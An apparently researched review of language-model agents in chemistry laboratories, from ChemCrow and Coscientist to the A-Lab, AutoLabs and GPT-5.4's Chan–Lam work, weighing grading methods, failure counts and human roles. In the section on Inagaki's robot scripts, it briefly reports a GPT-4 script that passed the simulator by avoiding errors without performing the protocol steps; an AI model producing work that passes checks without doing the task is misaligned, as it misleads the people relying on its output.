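The most precise scores are in the April 2023 preprint, from before the panel existed. Bran and colleagues graded the answers themselves, on an earlier set of 12 tasks. ChemCrow averaged 9.25 out of 10 for chemical correctness and GPT-4 averaged 4.79. For completing the task, they averaged 9.62 and 6.87. Bran and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of this grading and wrote that an impartial team of chemists should compare the answers. Scores of about 9.2 for ChemCrow and 4.8 for GPT-4 are therefore probably the authors' marks, not the panel's.

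The journal article charts the average scores from the later evaluation but doesn't state them in its main text, and the raw grades are in a separate data file. Bran and colleagues report that the panel favoured ChemCrow on correctness and completeness, especially on the harder tasks. The two systems scored about the same on quality of reasoning, which the researchers had expected because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. Their conclusion nevertheless lists reasoning among the areas in which ChemCrow did better.

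GPT-4 alone did better than ChemCrow on the easy syntheses, including DEET and paracetamol. Bran and colleagues attributed this to memorisation, which is very likely right for such common compounds. They had also told ChemCrow to prefer its tools to what GPT-4 already knew, so it could not use a good answer that GPT-4 remembered. A chemist who only wanted a written procedure for DEET, the compound in their main robot demonstration, would have got a better one from GPT-4 alone.

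The panel's averages come from at most 52 grades, not the 56 (four chemists times 14 tasks) that Bran and colleagues give as the sample size. The supplement has no scores for the task about a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, because ChemCrow stopped when its safety check found an explosive. The grades are also not independent, since four chemists who mark the same wrong synthesis will mostly agree that it is wrong. The evidence is closer to 13 comparisons, and error bars calculated as if there were 56 would be too narrow.

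### A grader that liked the wrong synthesis

Bran and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and called this grader EvaluatorGPT. Other researchers were already using language models this way, because a model can grade thousands of answers while a panel of chemists can grade only a few dozen. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4's answers higher scores on average, whereas the chemists preferred ChemCrow's.

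The chemists and EvaluatorGPT disagreed most clearly over Takemoto's catalyst. The chemists rated ChemCrow's one-step synthesis highly and marked the protecting groups in GPT-4's unworkable plan as unnecessary. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher grade, praised it for considering protecting groups and wrote that the answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

A reader has to follow a nitrogen atom through several reactions to see why the plan fails, and the molecule names in GPT-4's answer don't help. The first step should produce the starting alcohol with a silicon group attached, but GPT-4's name for the product describes a ring with silicon as one of its atoms. A chemist who sees the drawing notices this at once. GPT-4 could not reliably turn such names into structures, so as a grader it could judge little more than how the answer read. Bran and colleagues conclude,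 roughly, that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer.

GPT-4's instructions probably contributed. In the April preprint, Bran and colleagues prompted it to act as a teacher with two students and to consider only the clarity and quality of the thought process and whether the answer dealt with the whole problem. In the journal version, they still describe a grade based only on whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct. The panel scored the chemistry separately. A grader told to reward completeness will tend to favour answers that look complete, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would have graded with the panel's instructions, or with ChemCrow's tools to check the structures.

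Another example from the first preprint suggests that better instructions would not have been enough. A user asked about the hazards of making THC, the main active compound in cannabis. ChemCrow listed "HIV transmission risk" among the concerns about THC. That is not a hazard of the substance, and it probably came from a database entry about something else. EvaluatorGPT called the answer comprehensive and gave it 9 out of 10. It gave 5 to GPT-4, which had declined to discuss the synthesis and offered general safety advice.

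### The same question five times

The panel graded one answer per task from each system, so the grades don't measure how much a system's answers would vary between runs. Bran and colleagues tested that variation only by running the palladium-catalyst question five times, and GPT-4 misread the second product in two of those runs.

Two errors in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. ChemCrow was inconsistent even at the low temperature setting, so the panel's grade for a task could depend on which run the chemists saw.

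Bran and colleagues suggest that models trained on both text and molecular structures would make fewer mistakes of this kind. ChemCrow already had a simpler remedy, a tool that lists the reactive groups in a molecule. If GPT-4 had run it on the string for the second product, the tool would probably have reported no double bond outside the ring. GPT-4 did not call the tool because it had not identified its answer as uncertain. A developer could have made this check automatic, as the group did with the safety checks on synthesis targets.

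### What GPT-4 had to do without

GPT-4 had no tools or web access, which put it at a disadvantage on a question about the price of a molecule, since no model can answer that reliably from memory. Bran and colleagues chose tasks meant to test the use of chemistry tools, so a system without any was bound to lose some of them, and they acknowledge that their selection may be biased. The panel's result is good evidence that GPT-4 gave better chemical answers with the 18 tools than with none, but much weaker evidence that all 18 were needed.

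Comparing ChemCrow with GPT-4 plus a search engine would have been fairer. In Coscientist's tests of written syntheses, web search alone was enough for full marks on four of seven compounds, although those were common ones. A comparison with GPT-4 plus only IBM's planner would also have shown how much of ChemCrow's advantage on synthesis tasks came from the planner. It was probably a large part, since so many of the tasks were syntheses.

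The article and its supplement don't identify the four chemists or say whether they helped write the tasks, so their independence is hard to judge. These omissions matter more than the size of the panel, because four chemists are enough to spot a route that cannot work.

Later evaluations avoided some of these problems by asking questions with definite answers. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025) introduced ChemBench, which marks each answer right or wrong and compares models with human experts on the same questions. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored almost twice as high as the best expert in the study. This marking makes it harder for a fluent wrong answer to earn credit, but it suits short questions better than synthesis plans, which can have a sound route and useless quantities. The score also suggests that a newer model without tools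 would have done much better against ChemCrow than GPT-4 did in 2023, at least on questions of knowledge.

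## Other demonstrations of 2023 and 2024

Several other groups connected language models to laboratory work within a year of GPT-4's release. In most of their systems, the model read papers, wrote code or talked to the user, while a different program chose the experiments. Some groups counted failures, which Boiko and colleagues do not do for Coscientist's robot runs in their main text.

### Seven assistants and an optimiser

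Omar Yaghi's group at the University of California, Berkeley, makes porous crystals. A metal–organic framework (MOF) is a lattice of metal atoms and organic molecules with regular holes. A covalent organic framework (COF) has similar holes but no metal. Some of these materials take up water from dry air, and they generally hold more when the lattice is well ordered. In *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for recipes that give well-ordered samples of three such materials, one of them new.

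Zheng and colleagues used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, as seven assistants. Each had its own prompt and one job: planning, literature search, coding, robot operation, labware design, safety or data analysis. One assistant's written answer became input for the next. The researchers mention function calling, which lets a model request other programs itself, as a possible upgrade, so in 2023 people probably passed the text between assistants and ran the code.

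The assistants summarised published recipes, wrote the optimisation program, designed parts for a 3D printer and helped to run the robot that prepared the ingredients. A Bayesian optimiser, not the assistants, chose the recipes to test. For the MOFs, it varied five quantities at once: the amounts of metal and base, the volume of water, the time and the temperature.

The search for each MOF began with 12 random recipes. A microwave reactor heated the mixtures, and an X-ray diffractometer measured the products. An ordered crystal scatters X-rays into sharp peaks, so the group scored each sample by dividing the height of its main peak by the peak's width. The optimiser then used the scores to propose three new recipes at a time. Each search ended after 36 of these rounds, or 120 experiments in total.

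This comes close to a closed loop, although people almost certainly still moved samples between the machines. For MOF-321, the 120 reactions took 6,235 minutes, which Zheng and colleagues give as about four days. But each round depended on measurements from the round before, so someone had to be there between rounds. At eight hours a day, the reactions alone would have taken about 13 working days.

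The group then measured the surface area inside the pores of some of the samples from the amount of nitrogen gas they took up:

| Material | Experiments | Best surface area (m² per gram) | Theoretical maximum | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOF-321 | 120 | 1,875 | 2,025 | 93% |
| MOF-322 (new) | 120 | 1,584 | 1,686 | 94% |
| COF-323 | 82 | 1,459 | 1,550 | 94% |

Other chemists' samples of COF-323 had reached only 23 to 47 per cent of the maximum. These measurements are strong evidence that the recipes are good, because the optimiser was maximising something else. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a sample with a sharp X-ray peak can still have pores blocked by leftover starting material, and the nitrogen test would reveal the blockage.

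The evidence for the seven assistants is much weaker. Zheng and colleagues write that the system lets a single researcher match the productivity of a team, but their main text doesn't compare it with a chemist's own search or with the same optimiser run without ChatGPT. They also say that the search saved them from testing 99.998 per cent of the 6,101,172 possible recipes for MOF-321, but no chemist would have tested them all, and most differ from another recipe by only one small step in time or volume. Good recipes may not have been so hard to find either, since one of the five that the group lists as representative successes for MOF-322 was experiment 22, in the fourth round after the random start.

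The two MOFs needed different recipes. The listed successful syntheses of MOF-321 ran at 105 to 135 °C, and those of MOF-322 ran at 140 to 150 °C. Recipes that worked well for one sometimes gave poor crystals of the other. Finding a good recipe for a related material in the literature would therefore not have been enough, which is a reason to experiment, whether a person or a model chooses the experiments.

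### Robot scripts for changing a cell culture's medium

The study with the most complete count of failures came from Japan in April 2023. In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write OT-2 programs for replacing the medium, the nutrient liquid that cells in a dish live in, which has to be changed regularly. They ran the tests between 20 March and 3 April, before the Coscientist preprint appeared.

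The models received either a prompt that listed every step and the exact plate to use, or one that gave only the goal, roughly as a professor might put it to a graduate student. An ordinary program took the script from the model's answer and ran it in Opentrons' simulator, which checks a script without a robot. If the simulator reported an error, the message went back to the model, which could try up to five times in all.

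| Prompt | Model | Sessions | Passed at the first attempt | Passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Every step | GPT-4 | 22 | 13 | 21 |
| Goal only | GPT-3.5 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal only | GPT-4 | 17 | 3 | 12 |

The figure of 21 is probably slightly too high. The appendix lists two of those 22 sessions as cut short because OpenAI's service was busy, so at most 20 can have passed. Busy servers also caused most of GPT-4's failures with the goal-only prompt. Without those sessions, Inagaki and colleagues calculate a success rate of 92 per cent, which corresponds to 12 out of 13.

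GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made different mistakes. On the step-by-step task, four of GPT-3.5's ten first attempts failed because the script specified the wrong version of Opentrons' programming interface, and four contained invalid Python. None of GPT-4's 22 first attempts failed because of the version, and only one contained invalid Python. Four requested a file that did not exist, most likely a plate definition under a name that Opentrons doesn't use. Another four contained valid code for something the robot could not do.

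GPT-4 had no access to the manual in this set-up, but when the prompt listed every step, it passed the simulator on the first attempt more than half the time, and nearly always after a few error messages. This supports the suspicion that Coscientist needed its manual search mainly for the heater–shaker.

The goal-only prompt also mentioned PBS, a salt solution, and D-MEM, a common medium, without explaining what either was for. In the script that Inagaki and colleagues print, GPT-4 correctly used PBS to wash the cells and D-MEM as the fresh medium. The volumes were also reasonable, though the prompt did not always specify them. This is basic knowledge, and both liquids surely appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, but a program that only translated commands could not have worked out how to use them.

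All the success rates refer to the simulator, and no robot ran the scripts. The simulator cannot check whether a script washes the cells with the right liquid. Inagaki and colleagues also tried a longer protocol, an Opentrons procedure for measuring how many cells are alive. The script passed, but when they read it they found that it avoided errors without carrying out the steps. They don't report how many of the shorter scripts they read as closely.

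### A robot arm that chemists talk to

*Organa* (Darvish, Skreta and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm, built at the University of Toronto, that chemists instruct by typing or speaking. A language model first prompts the user for the goal, the available equipment and chemicals, an example experiment and a rule for when to stop. A camera locates the beakers, and the user tells the system what each one is for.

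The model then writes a description of the next experiment. An earlier program from the same group, CLAIRify, has a language model translate the description into XDL, a structured language for chemical procedures, and repeats the translation until the syntax is valid. Conventional planning software then calculates the arm's movements, so the language model never has to write movement commands. The software also schedules the devices so that several can work at once, which cut the average time per solution from 21.67 to 17.10 minutes.

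Three of Organa's four experiments were simple. It measured how much salt, sugar and alum dissolve in water, with errors of 7 to 12 per cent that Darvish and colleagues blame mainly on imprecise pouring. It also purified alum by recrystallisation and changed the colour of red cabbage juice with vinegar and baking soda.

The fourth was closer to research. Some batteries store energy in dissolved molecules called quinones, and the voltage at which a quinone gains or loses electrons depends on the acidity of the solution. As the pH rises, the voltage falls in a straight line up to a value called pKa1, then falls more slowly. Chemists want to know the slope of the line and pKa1. They have to polish the electrode before each measurement, a tedious job that Organa's arm did at a small polishing station.

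Each run covered six solutions, from pH 4 to pH 9. Darvish and colleagues report three runs in their results but two in their discussion. For comparison, eight chemists made the same measurements by hand on three solutions each.

| | Slope (millivolts per pH unit) | pKa1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (slope) and earlier literature (pKa1) | −59 | 7.68 |
| Organa, runs combined | −61.3 | 8.03 |
| Chemists, results combined | −62.7 | 8.02 |

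Organa's measurements were as good as the chemists', but both put the bend about a third of a pH unit too high, probably because they had very few points beyond it. Darvish and colleagues did not go above pH 9 because more strongly alkaline solutions would have been unsafe in a robotics laboratory.

In this experiment, unlike Coscientist's couplings, the language model received the results, compared them with what the user had said to expect, and then either alerted the user or proposed the next solution. Choosing among six solutions in a fixed range takes little chemical judgement, but the comparison with expectations is more interesting, and Darvish and colleagues tested it. Organa raised three false alarms in 40 experiments without a planted error and missed one of the eight planted errors. Eight trials are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, and the group had deliberately made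 the planted observations nonsensical. A subtler fault, such as the air bubble in Coscientist's caffeine run, would be harder to catch.

The chemists spent more than 30 minutes on average on three solutions when they worked by hand. Instructing Organa took them 7.35 minutes in writing and 4.27 minutes by voice, and they reported half as much frustration. Organa probably does save time on repetitive measurements, but the comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because someone still had to adjust the buffer solutions by hand and set up the beakers and tubes. The participants also belonged to the Matter Lab, the research group of Alán Aspuru-Guzik, one of the paper's senior authors, so they may have viewed laboratory robots more favourably than most chemists do. Even so, half of them were unsure whether they would trust a robot to complete an experiment alone.

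### From published papers to a humidity sensor

In *GPT-Lab*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Zhejiang Laboratory in Hangzhou used GPT models to search and read the literature before an experiment. They wanted a material that changes colour with humidity. The model turned this request into five search terms, discarded less relevant papers based on their titles and abstracts, and extracted from 500 papers the substances used and the purpose of each. This gave about fifty candidate reagents, 18 of which had a relevance score of at least 80 per cent.

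People then selected three coloured metal salts, four additives and the solvent isopropanol. The first 96 recipes were random, and a Bayesian optimiser chose the rest. A liquid handler that the group had already built mixed the recipes, and a camera in a dark box recorded how the samples changed colour as nitrogen of varying humidity flowed over them. The work took a week, and after five rounds of 96 samples the group picked two recipes that together measured relative humidity between 5 and 95 per cent with a typical error of 2.68 percentage points.

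The optimiser used more and more cobalt chloride as the rounds went on. Chemists have long used this salt in humidity indicators because it is blue when dry and pink when damp. The literature search included this obvious ingredient and the optimiser found good proportions for it, which is a useful check on both. But a chemist might have listed cobalt chloride without reading anything, and Qin and colleagues did not compare the model's list with one drawn up by a person.

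Their description of the system is also inconsistent. They claim "full automation without needing human intervention at each step", but concede that researchers had to filter the experimental parameters because GPT's knowledge outside the papers it had read was too limited. They add that its frequent errors required automatic checks and repeated attempts, which raised the cost considerably.

*Chemist-X* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gave the model more control of the machine. Its agent recommends conditions for a given reaction. GPT-4 writes the code to search chemical databases for the target molecule or similar ones, then runs a specialised model that ranks the possible conditions. In a test on published yields for Suzuki reactions, the ranking model's first suggestion gave a yield of 61 per cent, and the best of its first five gave 91 per cent.

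Chen and colleagues also tested how much documentation retrieval helps, a comparison missing from the main text of the Coscientist papers. They had GPT-4 write code for PubChem's search interface ten times each with no documentation, all of the documentation, a random section, and the section whose embedding was closest to the question. The closest section gave by far the highest success rate. Providing all of the documentation helped only a little and cost much more to process. This is good evidence that retrieving the right passage matters, at least for this interface and the GPT-4 of the time.

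Many laboratory instruments have no programming interface, only a screen with buttons. For these, Chemist-X uses videos of people operating the instrument to write code that moves and clicks the mouse. Chen and colleagues used this method to run Suzuki reactions on iChemFoundry, an automated platform in Hangzhou that weighs solids, keeps air out of the reactions and analyses the products. They describe the experiments as having no human in the loop, which may be true while the platform is running, but people had already recorded the demonstrations and fixed the range of starting materials, ligands, bases and solvents available to the system.

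### Who did what

| System | People | Language model | Machines and other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Research Group | Chose the materials and the quantities to vary; most likely moved the samples | Summarised papers; wrote the optimiser's code; helped to run the robot | Optimiser chose the recipes; robot, microwave reactor and diffractometer made and measured the samples |
| Scripts by Inagaki and colleagues | Wrote the prompts | Wrote and corrected the robot program | Simulator checked the program; no robot ran it |
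| Organa | Gave the goal and an example; prepared the bench; responded to alerts | Described each experiment; compared results with expectations | Planning software scheduled the work; arm, pump and instruments carried it out |
| GPT-Lab | Chose the ingredients from the model's list | Searched and summarised the papers | Optimiser chose the recipes; liquid handler and camera made and tested them |
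| Chemist-X | Set the range of options; recorded demonstrations | Wrote code for databases and for operating the instruments | Ranking model chose the conditions; automated platform ran and analysed the reactions |

In the ChatGPT Research Group, GPT-Lab and Chemist-X, a statistical or specially trained model decided what to test. ChemCrow was similar, since Bran and colleagues left the reaction planning to IBM's models. These four systems therefore give little evidence about whether a language model can pick good experiments. Coscientist tested this on one plate of coupling reactions and, in its yield game, on old data. The groups had practical reasons for using other models. Zheng and colleagues expected the optimiser to limit the damage from ChatGPT's false statements, and Qin and colleagues had seen that GPT's answers often needed checking.

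People also decided what the software could choose from. The optimiser in GPT-Lab could adjust the share of cobalt chloride in a recipe but could not try a salt the researchers had left off the list. Little is known about how much work this preparation took. Only Darvish and colleagues timed the people, and they counted only the time users spent interacting with Organa.

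## What language models added to laboratories that were already automated

For years before GPT-4, chemists had been building robots that chose their own experiments. The model's contribution is easiest to see by comparing it with what those robots could already do.

### Robots that chose experiments before GPT-4

According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's group later built two robots, Adam and Eve. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, ran experiments to decide between them and revised the probability of each. Eve screened compounds for drug discovery and used each round of results to choose what to test next. King credits Eve with the basic design of the self-driving laboratory. He is judging his own work, but later chemical robots did follow the same cycle.

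Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow built robots that searched for reactivity rather than a particular product. *An autonomous organic reaction search engine for chemical reactivity* (Dragone, Sans and colleagues, 2017) describes a machine that searched among 64 possible combinations. It measured each mixture without purifying it and pursued the most reactive ones, so it needed to run only a fraction of the 64.

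Jarosław Granda, Cronin and colleagues followed in 2018 with a more capable robot. Pumps filled six vials, and each finished mixture flowed through infrared, mass and nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers. According to the review *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application*, a classifier compared the spectra before and after to decide whether anything had reacted. The robot had no chemical knowledge, only a record of which ingredients had gone into each vial.

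After the robot had run about a tenth of roughly 1,000 combinations, its software could predict the reactivity of the others. Cronin's group later put the accuracy at more than 86 per cent in *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials*, while the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology Driven Modern Drug Discovery and Development* gives about 80 per cent. A chemist followed up the predictions by hand and found four new reactions.

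Other machines improved known reactions. In flow chemistry, the reactants move through tubing and small reactors instead of sitting in a flask, which makes it easy to measure the product as it comes out. The review *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes a flow system of this period that optimised six kinds of reaction, including Suzuki and Buchwald–Hartwig couplings. Chemists loaded the reagents and set limits for each variable, and an algorithm then chose the conditions.

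In 2019 Connor Coley and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined a flow system with ASKCOS, a retrosynthesis planner trained on millions of published reactions. The review *Machine Learning in Unmanned Systems for Chemical Synthesis* presents this pairing as an example of how to go from a target structure to its automated synthesis. A robotic arm assembled the modules needed for each route, and the platform made 15 drugs or drug-like compounds. Expert chemists still had to supply the practical details of each procedure.

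In 2020, Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a robot arm on wheels to search for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water with light. The robot carried vials between instruments and ran 688 experiments across ten variables in eight days, with a Bayesian optimiser choosing each batch. The best mixtures were six times as active as the starting mixtures.

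The nearest predecessor of Coscientist's couplings came in 2022, when Nicholas Angello, Martin Burke and colleagues at the University of Illinois used a closed loop of robotic experiments and machine learning to look for conditions that suit many Suzuki couplings at once. They worked with heteroaryl compounds, which have atoms such as nitrogen in their rings and are often difficult to couple. Their conditions gave twice the average yield of a widely used benchmark.

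Each of these machines did a job its builders had prepared it for. Takahashi, Kuwahara and Takahashi (2025), in *AI and automation*, write that most automated systems are still specialised for particular reactions or conditions, and that commercial platforms such as RoboRXN often cost millions of dollars.

### The A-Lab

Unlike Coscientist, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory did not use GPT-4. It makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates, by mixing solid ingredients and heating them until their atoms rearrange into a new crystal. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which *Nature* published three weeks before the Coscientist paper. They corrected the article in January 2026, and the figures below come from the corrected version, titled *An autonomous laboratory for the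 accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

The targets came from databases of compounds that quantum-mechanical calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses searched for similar known materials and suggested up to five recipes, and another model suggested the temperature. Robot arms moved each sample through three stations. The first mixed the powders, the second heated them, and the third ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target compound. If none of the initial recipes gave a product that was more than 50 per cent target, an algorithm proposed new recipes.

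This algorithm, ARROWS³, assumes that solids usually react two at a time. The A-Lab keeps a list of the pairs that have reacted and what they formed. ARROWS³ uses the list to avoid ingredients that first turn into a very stable intermediate, because little energy is then left to drive the last step. One target was a calcium iron phosphate. Two possible intermediates would have released only 8 millielectronvolts per atom in forming it. A recipe that went through a different intermediate left 77 millielectronvolts per atom for the last step and raised the yield by about 70 per cent.

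In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 targets. Models trained on the literature had suggested the recipes for 30 of them. The feedback loop improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had no yield at first. But ARROWS³ could not order a second grinding. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

### What the A-Lab had made

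The article originally claimed 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets. Chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London disputed this in a preprint of 8 January 2024. In the journal version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the robots and the recipe planning impressive but conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials.

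Their main objection concerns disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same positions, whereas in an ordered crystal each element has its own positions. The databases behind the A-Lab list only ordered structures, because the calculations cannot represent a position that is partly one element and partly another. A well-known disordered material can therefore appear in the database as an ordered compound that nobody has reported. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

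Leeman and colleagues also objected to the software's use of Rietveld refinement to analyze the diffraction patterns. This method adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match shows that the target may be present, but a mixture of known compounds or leftover ingredients might match equally well. They argued that anyone claiming a new material has to test those explanations too, and that automated refinement isn't yet reliable enough.

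In an early reply reported in a Chemistry World column, one of the A-Lab's authors accepted that people would have done the characterisation better and added that "a human in the loop is still required". The formal answer took two years. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original article, which stated that, to the authors' knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected version drops that statement and removes the word "novel" from the title.

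The group also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. The group removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and declared four inconclusive. They report that, for each of the 36, only a model that includes the target fits the data satisfactorily. But they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and many of those versions may be the known materials that Leeman and colleagues had identified. Most likely, the A-Lab made most of its targets, often with prominent by-products, and little or none of what it made was new.

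The software had counted the four inconclusive cases as successes. In a closed loop, such a mistake makes the system stop searching too early. The recent review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still credits the A-Lab with the original figure of 41 new compounds, despite the correction.

### What GPT-4 changed, function by function

The table compares Coscientist and ChemCrow with the automated laboratories that did not use a general-purpose language model.

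| Function | Laboratories without GPT-4 | Coscientist and ChemCrow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking requests | Specialist software, or a target structure | A sentence in plain English | New |
| Reading manuals | Developers programmed each instrument in advance | GPT-4 looked up unfamiliar commands | New |
| Writing and repairing code | Fixed control programs; IBM's model wrote lists of operations | GPT-4 wrote Python and corrected it after error messages | New for a general-purpose model |
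| Recalling conditions | Models trained on published reactions | GPT-4's memory, web search and IBM's models | Easier to reach |
| Choosing the next experiment | Algorithms that used fresh measurements | No physical reaction led to another | Weaker |
| Handling materials | Robots also moved samples between instruments | Robots ran the reactions; people moved Coscientist's plates | No better, and weaker in Coscientist |
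| Judging results | Software read spectra or diffraction patterns | Software read the colour test; people most likely judged the products | Weaker |

The main limitation of the older laboratories was their narrow range of tasks. Coscientist used the same Planner to draw patterns on a plate, identify coloured solutions, run palladium couplings and write a request for Emerald's chromatograph. For these jobs, Boiko's group changed the prompts and added a command for the plate reader, whereas the Glasgow robot or the A-Lab would have needed new software for almost any of them. King also sees the benefit of language-model agents as reducing the software a laboratory has to write for each task. He warns that they must be more reliable than a chatbot, because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

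By 2020, Cronin's group already had a program that translated published procedures into XDL for its synthesis robot, and IBM's operations model had also learned from written procedures. Both were made for one kind of document, whereas GPT-4 could also use an unfamiliar manual page, as it did with the heater–shaker.

Before GPT-4, chemists could already get conditions for known reactions from ASKCOS, IBM's models or the A-Lab's recipe models. GPT-4 made this knowledge available to chemists who had not learned to use those programs. ChemCrow's contribution was also easier access, since Bran and colleagues conceded that its tools would probably work as well one at a time. GPT-4 did not make the knowledge more accurate, as its unworkable route to Takemoto's catalyst shows.

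The 2023 demonstrations were weakest at using results from their own experiments, which was the older robots' main strength. Coscientist did not use physical results to optimise its couplings, and its yield game replayed data that other laboratories had published. The robots in Liverpool and Illinois and the A-Lab all changed their plans according to what they had just measured. The Glasgow robot decided for itself whether a reaction had taken place. ChemCrow did not receive the data needed to tell, and neither did Coscientist in its couplings.

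The design of a language-model agent does not require these gaps. The A-Lab's control software accepts jobs from "decision-making agents" as well as from people, so a developer could in principle connect a language model to it. The 2023 demonstrations do not show whether the model would choose better experiments than the algorithm it replaced.

### AutoLabs and the return of fixed rules

Some later developers returned part of the language model's work to ordinary software. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a plain-language request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a liquid handler made by Unchained Labs. A supervising model assigns work to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and put the procedure in order. A separate stage checks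 for mistakes.

Coscientist's Planner wrote the robot's program itself. In AutoLabs, the models write a simpler structured list, and mostly rule-based code translates this into the machine's file. Panapitiya and colleagues chose this because a language model may still get the file wrong after several revisions, while fixed rules produced it reliably. A person checks the procedure before it runs.

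The group tested 20 arrangements of models on five requests, running each one ten times and comparing the results with human-written procedures. The choice of model made the biggest difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o answers directly, while its o3-mini has had extra training to work through problems in steps. Switching all the agents to o3-mini reduced the average error in chemical amounts by 83 per cent.

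One request was for solutions containing up to 1 per cent of an additive, which the robot would dispense from a stock that was only 1 per cent additive. To reach 1 per cent in 500 microlitres, nearly all of the liquid has to be stock. The models without the extra training treated the stock as pure additive, so 5 microlitres would seem to be enough, and the solution would be a hundred times too weak. The robot would give no error message, because it can dispense 5 microlitres just as easily.

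Tools and retrieval gave mixed results. In a test with 28 per cent ammonia solution, the model passed only the word "ammonia" to a calculator, which used the wrong concentration. Supplying procedures from three similar experiments improved the steps in one arrangement and made them slightly worse in another. Chen and colleagues had found a large benefit when they gave GPT-4 the right section of a programming manual, but past procedures are a less exact guide and can contain details that do not apply.

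Human help didn't always improve the procedures. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the system's questions without correcting its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult requests, the resulting procedures were less accurate than when a program answered every question with "Please use your best judgment and proceed". An expert on the robot did much better, but still overlooked missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate.

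All five of the expert's procedures ran in Big Kahuna's simulation mode. The group also ran two of them on the machine, preparing a set of calibration samples and a set of electrolyte solutions, which only require measuring and mixing. The three procedures that involved a chemical reaction were only simulated, so AutoLabs has so far carried out less chemistry than Coscientist, although AutoLabs's instructions were tested far more.

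### Ten thousand couplings with GPT-5.4

OpenAI has gone much further with physical experiments by working with companies that own large automated laboratories. In one project, it connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making a protein in a test tube, using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. The cost of the protein fell to about 40 per cent below a published benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, and Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal".

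The project closest to Coscientist's chemistry appeared in June 2026. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, Molecule.one's AI system and automated laboratory, on the Chan–Lam coupling. This reaction joins a nitrogen atom to the carbon of a boronic acid, but it gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of nitrogen compounds important in many medicines.

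Chemists asked GPT-5.4 for ways to improve the reaction, and it generated and ranked thousands of proposals. After each of the work's three phases, chemists reviewed a shortlist and steered the model with further prompts, according to *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* by sjastrzebski, who led the project at Molecule.one. The chemists chose four proposals to test in the laboratory. One was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, a stable compound that chemists had mostly used in this reaction to study its mechanism.

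Maria turned the proposal into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and analysed the raw data. Chemists helped prepare reagents and equipment and made small corrections to the plans, the largest being to exclude a solvent that might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told R&D World that GPT-5.4 then examined the results and proposed another round of experiments. Coscientist's coupling experiments did not include this step.

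The two rounds came to 10,080 reactions, which would take a chemist running three every working day about 13 years. TEMPO did best among ten oxidants. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose by about half, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 per cent went from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. In the second round, a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well. When chemists repeated 14 combinations by hand on a larger scale, the yield improved in 11 and more than doubled in eight.

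The repeats by hand make the chemical result fairly solid, although OpenAI acknowledges that no independent laboratory has reproduced it yet. The evidence about GPT-5.4's judgement is more mixed. The model initially doubted that TEMPO would raise the yield and proposed it mainly to learn about the mechanism. sjastrzebski thinks the model would probably have dropped the idea if experiments had been scarcer, and finds its reasoning about mechanisms sometimes unclear or simplistic. With only two rounds, the model also made just one decision based on physical results, which is little evidence of how well it would guide a longer search.

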